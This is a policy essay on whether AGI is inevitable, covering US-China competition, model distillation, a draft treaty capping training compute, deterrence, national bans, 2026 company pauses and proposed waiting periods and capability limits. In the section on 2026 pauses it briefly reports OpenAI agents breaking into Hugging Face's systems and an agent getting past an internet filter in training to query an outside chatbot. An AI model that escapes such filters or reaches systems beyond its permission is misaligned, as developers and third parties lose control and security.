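China's progress is partly a result of America's. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and so faces less wind. The companies distil American models, which means they train their own models on the American models' answers. They also copy techniques that American companies have shown to work, and buy training data for much less once it is a few months old.

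The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, has tried to measure how much this helps. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on the usual relationship between compute and capability. The institute estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work closely. Evidence on distillation is scarce, so estimates of its effect could easily be wrong by several months.

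When the leader slows down, its followers have less to copy. Suppose that following American models saves Chinese companies about six months, and that American companies start holding back each new model for six more months of safety testing. Chinese companies would then wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so America's real lead may hardly change. ChinaTalk thinks it might even grow.

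Limits on compute would reduce America's lead more, but perhaps by less than one would guess. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, and each doubling is worth the same, then American companies that gave up half their compute would lose a little over three months of their lead. ChinaTalk expects such restrictions to shrink the lead without eliminating it, and infers that America could regulate AI without waiting for an agreement with China.

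That inference is reasonable for a moderate slowdown, but it relies on past trends. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, companies that let them might pull ahead of the others much faster than those trends suggest. A complete American halt would also be different. If China kept up its present pace, it would reach today's American level in about seven months, though it would probably take longer without new American models to copy. America can slow the frontier by itself for a while, but it can't keep China from reaching AGI just by stopping its own companies.

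Chinese companies may not be able to copy American models as freely in future. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data collected by those who train models on its models' outputs by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The safeguards hide a model's reasoning, but a customer who uses a model to write software can still see each action it takes. ChinaTalk says China has copied most and come closest to America in this kind of coding work, which also helps build the next model.

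### What China says it wants

If China is not trying to win a race to AGI, the claim that it won't slow down is much weaker. The Chinese government's stated aim is to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to Recorded Future. A country could do that by using AI well in its factories and hospitals, without being first to superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues find that China doesn't obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to beat America to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing to do so is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that technology companies, which gain from competitive policies, do much of the lobbying.

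Some Chinese companies do aim at superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to develop it, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think-tank, cited this plan as evidence that China would carry on if America stopped. The plan is fair evidence about Alibaba, but weaker evidence of what the Chinese government would permit if it came to think superintelligence was dangerous to the Communist Party.

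Chinese analysts also doubt American intentions. Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who say that both sides of the American debate want to contain China. Their claim is partly propaganda, but the suspicion has some basis. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* explains that if American politicians slow their own companies, they will want to slow Chinese ones too, to avoid handing China a victory. Because the distrust is so deep, experts in China doubt that the two governments can agree on new principles.

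Chip controls protect America's lead and so may make it more willing to slow down. But Chinese leaders can reasonably see the controls as part of a race, which makes trust harder to build.

### The American case for racing

Business Today reports that President Donald Trump rejected calls in September 2026 for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". *Please don't win the AI race* quotes him saying on another occasion that America had started the AI race and that "America is going to win it".

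The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that America would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that companies should be accountable for what they create but that America must stay ahead. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

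If AGI brings great military power, a government that let a hostile state get it first would be failing to protect its citizens. The American Enterprise Institute's warning that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" is therefore a serious argument against a long halt by America alone, but it doesn't apply to a moratorium that binds China too.

Rendall and colleagues object that at most one country can win, and it may not be America. A race could also lead to war, or to a system that neither country controls, in which case even the country that finished first would not have won. They warn that China may feel forced to race if it believes America is racing. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons, which gave America great influence but also created a risk of nuclear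 war. President Kennedy put that risk at between one in three and one in two during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has behaved as if only winning the AI race mattered. America has at times loosened its export controls, for instance by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. China has in effect blocked imports of those chips to encourage its companies to use domestic ones, which it would hardly do if it thought its survival depended on reaching superintelligence first.

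Some people want America to lead in AI so that it has time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let America take extra time on safety when it mattered most. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, similarly argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, so they should keep that lead as large as possible.

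This is better than racing for its own sake, but a lead makes AI safer only if whoever holds it is willing to give part of it up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead America would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that Americans keep seeing China as about to catch up, even though evaluations over the past year have consistently put it behind. If that anxiety doesn't depend on the size of the lead, a larger lead won't reduce it.

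## Whether governments could prevent or delay AGI

To enforce an agreement to hold back AGI, America and China would each have to control their own companies and check that the other was doing the same.

### What a government would have to watch

Training a frontier model takes specialised chips, a place to run them and people who know how to do it. Software is easy to copy and hide, so most plans for controlling AI start with the chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate how many companies and people matter at each stage. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders think superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone.

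| Stage | How many in 2025 | What inspectors could record |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for advanced chips | One maker, ASML | Where each machine goes |
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC makes about 90%; two or three plants probably make most AI chips | Every AI chip that leaves a plant |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | Two or three main makers | Sales to chip companies |
| Chip design | Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips | Customers and deliveries |
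| Frontier research | About 5,000 researchers at the leading companies | Employers and research topics |

China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too. But an advanced chip factory is very hard to build in secret.

Chips that companies have already installed are harder to account for. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, from its size and power use, and can probably find one with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The number of sites to inspect therefore depends on the smallest cluster that matters. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

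Governments can turn control of chips into a limit on training, because the size of a training run is the number of operations, or individual calculations, that it uses:

operations = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds

An H100 can do about 10^15 useful operations a second. At that rate, 16 H100s would take about a week to do 10^22 operations and about two years to do 10^24. With 10,000 H100s, 10^26 operations would take about four months.

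### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty to prevent superintelligence, with America and China as the first members of its governing council. They define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would probably prevent AGI too, because they want to halt progress before AI systems can automate AI research.

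It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that many. Developers could train existing models further using up to 10^23 operations. Any run above 10^22 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

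Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it in a declared facility. Owners could still use their chips to run existing models. Inspectors would check this with cameras and power meters, and by repeating some of the declared work. They could also require chips to be connected by slow cables, which are good enough for running a model but not for training one.

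The treaty would also ban work on more efficient AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars could continue.

If any country tried to build superintelligence anyway, including one that had never joined the treaty, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

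The draft treaty has a serious gap in enforcement at undeclared sites. A surprise inspection needs the consent of every council member, so America and China, the two strongest members, could each block inspections on their own territory, as well as any finding that they had broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries gather their own intelligence and by letting any member act on credible evidence without waiting for the council. Enforcement between America and China at hidden sites would therefore depend on spying and the threat of force.

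### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested relying on that threat directly in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on it and secretly interfering with its training runs, then use cyberattacks, and finally strike its data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to try. The three also want governments to track advanced chips and keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

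Threatening to attack a rival's AGI project requires less trust than a treaty, because nobody has to believe a rival's promise. But it works only if rivals notice the project and are willing to attack it. AI improves in small steps, so there may never be a moment that clearly justifies bombing a nuclear-armed country. If engineers keep copies of their model elsewhere, an attack would delay the project but not end it. And if America and China advanced at the same speed, neither might feel threatened enough to attack, and both could reach AGI. The scheme is therefore better suited to preventing one country from dominating the others than to preventing AGI.

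### A ban in one country

A national ban is easier to enforce, because a government can already inspect and punish companies on its own territory. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty".

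The summaries don't make clear whether the bill would also ban AGI. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as an AI that exceeds people across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. But MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) cites a summary of the bill that also covers systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording would cover AGI, and perhaps some existing models.

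An American ban wouldn't bind other countries, and Chinese companies are only months behind. The bill does direct the American government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to reach today's frontier, and AGI may take much longer.

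The bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times. If it doesn't pass before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The day before they announced it, President Trump told the United Nations that America would "only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* notes that he seemed unaware of the word's technical meaning. He had told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake.

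### Why a limit on training wears out

As researchers find better methods, they can train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 / 3^5, or about 4 × 10^23, after five years, and someone could build it without breaking a limit of 10^24.

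*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the compute needed was falling about fourfold a year.

| Speed of the fall | Operations needed after five years, starting from 10^26 | Time until the need falls to 10^24 |
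|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold a year (halves every 14 months) | 5 × 10^24 | 7.8 years |
| 3-fold a year | 4 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 4-fold a year | 1 × 10^23 | 3.3 years |
| 5.3-fold a year (halves every 5 months) | 2 × 10^22 | 2.8 years |

On these figures, a limit of 10^24 operations would block a system that now takes 10^26 for three to eight years. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

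Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell 3-fold a year, then after three years a cluster of 16 H100s would be as useful as 432 are now. To keep the same level of control, inspectors would have to watch every H100, and before long powerful home computers too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

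That is why they want to restrict research as well. If a research ban slowed the fall to 1.3-fold a year, a 10^26 run would take about 17 years to shrink to 10^24, instead of four. They think such a ban could work because few people have the necessary skills. The published contributor lists for six leading models add up to only 2,708 names.

A ban on AGI research would be hard to enforce against small groups. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and some ideas need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware to test. In the United States, a ban on publishing research might also violate the right to free speech. The US government treats certain nuclear information as secret even if a private citizen discovers it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. A research ban would probably still slow progress a good deal, because companies couldn't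 openly hire people or spend billions to do the work, but nobody knows by how much.

### Hidden chips and released models

Suppose a government hid 1,000 H100s that inspectors might miss. The chips would need about three years to do 10^26 operations, so the treaty would be a real obstacle at first. But they could do 10^24 operations in 12 days. If five years of progress reduced the computation needed for the same result from 10^26 operations to 4 × 10^23, the chips could finish the run in five days.

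Scher and colleagues reply that a large secret project would need many researchers, and that foreign spies or whistleblowers would probably expose it. But the Soviet Union hid much of its huge biological weapons programme for years, so their argument is only moderately reassuring. AI chips are easier to trace than microbes, though, because almost all of them come from a few factories that keep sales records.

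A treaty can't recall models that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had published the weights of many of them. The treaty limits further training of these models but doesn't count prompting as training, so users could still find better ways to instruct an old model. If governments acted before anyone had released an AGI, many useful and somewhat dangerous models would remain available, but none would be AGI.

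### The powers it takes and the benefits it delays

Enforcing a treaty would give governments a lot of power. Officials could inspect training data, which may include private medical and banking records, and track where researchers work. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. This is a good reply if superintelligence is close, but if it isn't, people would live under surveillance for years and get little protection in return.

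A halt would also delay any good AGI might do. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, 60 million people whom it could have saved would die during a ten-year delay. That is about 0.7% of the world's population, so, counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If AGI could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to cut that chance by about 3.6 points.

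Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction from advanced AI is unacceptable. But the case for a delay depends on how much it would reduce that risk, which depends on whether researchers would use the time to learn how to control these systems. Scher and colleagues think a five-year delay might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want a treaty that could last for decades.

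### Whether the choice expires

The treaty's designers assume that governments mainly need to control training. In August 2025, they thought it wasn't clear that existing systems could do enough research to bring superintelligence much closer. But if a model can do that research, just running it is dangerous, and inspectors have to find out what millions of users are asking it to do. Scher and colleagues say verification might then become impossible. The assumption about training is less safe now that testers score new models on recursive self-improvement.

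AI-run research could also make any compute threshold outdated sooner. If it tripled the pace of progress, so that the compute needed for a given capability fell 3-fold every four months, the compute needed to match a 10^26 run would fall to 10^24 in about 17 months instead of four years. Nobody has shown that AI systems can sustain such a pace, and a shortage of chips for experiments might prevent it. But if a government waits for proof, its planned threshold may already be too high.

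Better inspection technology could give governments more time. Scher and colleagues expect that engineers would need another two to five years to develop chips that inspectors could securely monitor remotely, and perhaps one or two more to refit existing chips. That is about as long as the threshold might last. A government that wants to be able to stop AGI in 2030 therefore has good reason to start tracking chips and funding this research now, even if it has not decided whether to stop AGI.

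If the threshold failed, governments would lose a less disruptive way to prevent AGI but would still have more drastic options. Scher and colleagues say that if governments dismantled existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. This would be far more disruptive than inspections, partly because people would lose the AI services they already use. It would also fail if researchers learned to train AGI on ordinary computers.

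### What governments have done so far

By December 2026, the American government had mostly asked for voluntary cooperation. In June, Trump signed an order creating a process for developers to voluntarily share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord has no legal force, so it can't stop a company that decides to go ahead with development.

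Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine developers that refuse. But this power applies only to models that companies offer in Europe, so a company could still build AGI in Texas and keep it off the European market. California requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but the law does not let the state block a model.

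America and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In November America's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

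Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said the same day that America opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China said both sides had promised to cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

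These talks resemble the early steps toward a treaty but are still far from one. Scher and colleagues describe six stages by which their agreement might come about. Officials set up a direct channel in the second stage, and limits on training take effect only in the fourth. Neither government has publicly proposed such limits. The United States has restricted chip exports to slow China, not its own companies.

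### Which kind of inevitability survives

The claim that someone will build AGI whatever any one government does is mostly right, since even America, acting alone, could only delay it.

The claim that all governments acting together couldn't prevent AGI is much weaker, at least for the next several years. Frontier training still depends on a few chip factories and large data centres, and a treaty that controlled them would probably delay AGI by years. Such a treaty is technically feasible, so AGI by 2030 is inevitable only if the treaty is politically impossible. Many people think it is, and Trump's opposition to global rules is good evidence that America won't sign one while he is president. But his term ends in January 2029, and the draft treaty could take effect within months if both countries wanted it.

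The case for inevitability is strongest when the claim is only that someone will build AGI eventually. To prevent that, governments would have to keep tightening their controls for as long as people know how to make computers. A treaty that lasted thirty years would not disprove the claim, but it would delay AGI for most of the career of anyone starting work now.

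## Choosing the pace and the kind of AI

A thirty-year treaty would affect when AGI arrives. People can also choose whether anyone builds it, what form it takes and who builds it. Someone sure that AGI is coming can still care a great deal about when it arrives, how it is designed and who owns it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects stopping AI development. He thinks the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, so he also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

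At the extremes, choosing the pace or the kind of AI becomes choosing whether to build AGI at all. A delay that never ends amounts to not building it. If every country allowed only AI that needs a person to direct each step, nobody would have AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, because that definition covers only highly autonomous systems. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable can therefore accept a delay or a change of design, but not one that would prevent AGI altogether.

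Who builds AGI matters even if its date and design are fixed. In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of two ways that AI could go very badly, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Humans could lose control of the future to AI, or power could become concentrated in one person or company. A slower pace might give people time to prevent the loss of control, but it would do little about the concentration of power if the same company were still the only one to build AGI.

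### What companies held back in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its own work at least twice. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It says in *People must remain in control of the future* that this came at a "real competitive cost". The Press Trust of India traced the September pause to an agent that had got past an internet filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards.

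OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and says OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. He wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was too slow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company had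 also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at spotting misuse.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt.

Anthropic is not obliged to do any of this again. In February 2026 it removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

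Anthropic's rivals kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same period. Anthropic also released new models, including Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

### How much six weeks is worth

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates, a company that loses six weeks (about 1.4 months) forgoes growth of about 27%, since 2^(1.4/4) ≈ 1.27. If its best model would otherwise have handled 20-hour tasks by some date, it would handle tasks of just under 16 hours instead.

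| Length of delay | Growth in task length forgone |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% |
| Six weeks | 27% |
| 60 days | 41% |
| 90 days | 67% |
| One year | 700% (an eightfold increase) |

Anthropic probably gave up less than 27%, because it delayed only pre-training. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, Anthropic's engineers could still improve existing models through further training, though the company also moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work.

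Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair in commercial terms, since six weeks is half the lead of a company that is three months ahead. But in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he hoped that slowing down would allow "an extra year or two" to work on alignment, and six weeks is about a ninth of a year.

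Outsiders also can't check the delay properly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day pre-training begins. The best evidence is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed on 26 October, in which the company told investors it had delayed a new model by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but it was not a new concession in November.

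Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so it's hard to tell how investors felt about the delay, though they didn't obviously object to it.

A leading developer therefore has some freedom to slow down. Anthropic had used it before, when it held back its model Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company a significant part of its lead of several months. It may hardly have slowed the frontier, since other companies kept releasing models. No company has yet tested how its investors and staff would react if it paused development for a year, or if it held back after a rival had overtaken it.

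### A letter from the employees

In July 2026, employees of the frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 of them have signed. They wrote that the world might need to slow down to gain time if AI research became automated, but that every company and country was under intense pressure not to do so alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

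The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge matters in a trust dilemma because worried engineers at different companies can't coordinate if each thinks the others are content.

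Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The pauses later that year are consistent with his claim, because they were delays of only a few weeks. They suggest that companies will slow down a little without an agreement but would need one to slow down a lot.

### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. He says parts of this would need government support because of legal obstacles, presumably including competition law. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

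Letting evaluators in is the only one of these measures that a company can take alone. Anthropic immediately committed to doing so, and OpenAI did the same. Zvi Mowshowitz says the companies have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

Amodei's November essay turns the plan into five principles for legislation:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally.
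- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the authorities could block dangerous ones.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
- The authorities would block models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

The waiting period is meant to prevent AI from recursively improving itself without any human involvement. Amodei says current models can't do this but may be able to soon. They already help people improve AI. METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to AI. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait slows the loop in which each model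 speeds up work on the next, and gives people time to study a model before it helps develop its successor.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In that model, a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.

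By these figures, Amodei would need a much longer wait to get his extra year. The 60-day wait produced about 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting, and at that rate a year's delay would take a wait of about 174 days after every new AI model. The true figure is probably higher, because the delay per day of waiting seems to fall as the wait gets longer (it was about 2.6 days for the 14-day wait). These estimates rest on one model of a process that nobody has observed, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but the basic reason for the small effect is convincing.

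The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's approach is far too timid. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was suggesting about 50. After reading the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He thinks the driver has to stop the car. He calls it optimistic to assume that Anthropic would need six more generations of models after recursive self-improvement took off, but even then, 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days.

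Amodei would reply that developers learn as they go. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, whereas today's models provide plenty of useful evidence. This is a decent argument for slowing down instead of stopping. But it supports a wait only if researchers learn enough during it, and a 60-day wait ends whether or not they have. His fifth principle avoids this problem because the authorities would hold a model back until safety had caught up.

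Countries could regulate AI domestically before reaching an international agreement. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that this order may be good, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is also more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones, though fairly pessimistic about both.

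### Limits on capability

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to share two principles. The first would limit how smart superintelligence gets relative to people, and the second would require developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. OpenAI thinks even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it was far beyond human understanding.

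A capability limit needs something to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. The text is divided into N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability p to each token that actually comes next. Then:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p

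A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models on a held-out part of the company's own code. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, each converts to the typical probability that the model assigns to the right token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI's models could do |
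|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason usefully in written steps |
| 0.76 | 47% | Produce major new results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Small changes in the score have come with very large changes in ability. Pachocki expects more such changes between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before crossing it. For example, they might need a better way to monitor AI than reading its written reasoning, a common method now. He doesn't propose a number for the limit.

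A limit on perplexity has one big advantage over a limit on compute. More efficient training methods wouldn't weaken it, because perplexity measures how good the pre-trained model is rather than how much computing went into it.

Pachocki admits that perplexity has four weaknesses as a measure. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't capture improvements made after pre-training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because text is partly unpredictable. Near that minimum, a tiny improvement in the score could mean a big jump in intelligence.

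The failure to count later training looks like the most serious of these. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and the switch to reasoning models. An agreement among developers in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress. A perplexity limit would therefore also need tests of what finished models can do.

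Other developers would also have to accept the limit. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says other companies' scores are unavailable, and it is unclear whether Anthropic or the developers of open-weight models would agree to a shared limit.

### Tools or autonomous systems

Anthony Aguirre wants people to build a different kind of AI, not just to reach AGI more slowly. He is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, as full AGI does. He would keep full AGI and superintelligence off limits, but allow systems that lack at least one of the three traits or have it only in moderation.

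This would still allow a lot of useful AI. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can far outperform any person at that task without being general. An "oracle" that answers questions on any subject can be general and intelligent but passive. Aguirre also accepts general systems with human but not superhuman ability, though he wants great care with anything close to the triple combination. Developers could connect several limited systems, with people overseeing the whole.

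Aguirre acknowledges that tools can be dangerous. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can kill someone but doesn't decide to, and an autonomous general system to a pet tiger.

His proposal is an example of what Nick Bostrom calls differential technological development. Even if Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is true, people can influence the order in which capabilities arrive. They can slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, so that the protection is ready first. For instance, a country might fund software that repairs security flaws before it allows agents that can exploit them.

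Anthropic's 14-day wait applies this idea on a very small scale, since a new model can work on safety immediately but on capability only after two weeks. But the two kinds of work are hard to separate, because research that makes a model better at following instructions may make it both safer and more useful. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety.

The main objection to Aguirre is that autonomous systems will outcompete tools. The writer Gwern Branwen made this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), and Barnett and colleagues make a similar one about AI that replaces workers. A tool is slower because it has to wait for people. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each of which takes an AI one minute, and a person needs ten minutes to check each step and start the next. The job takes more than 18 hours with a tool, but less than two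 with an agent that works alone. Branwen adds that agents can become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from and run their own experiments.

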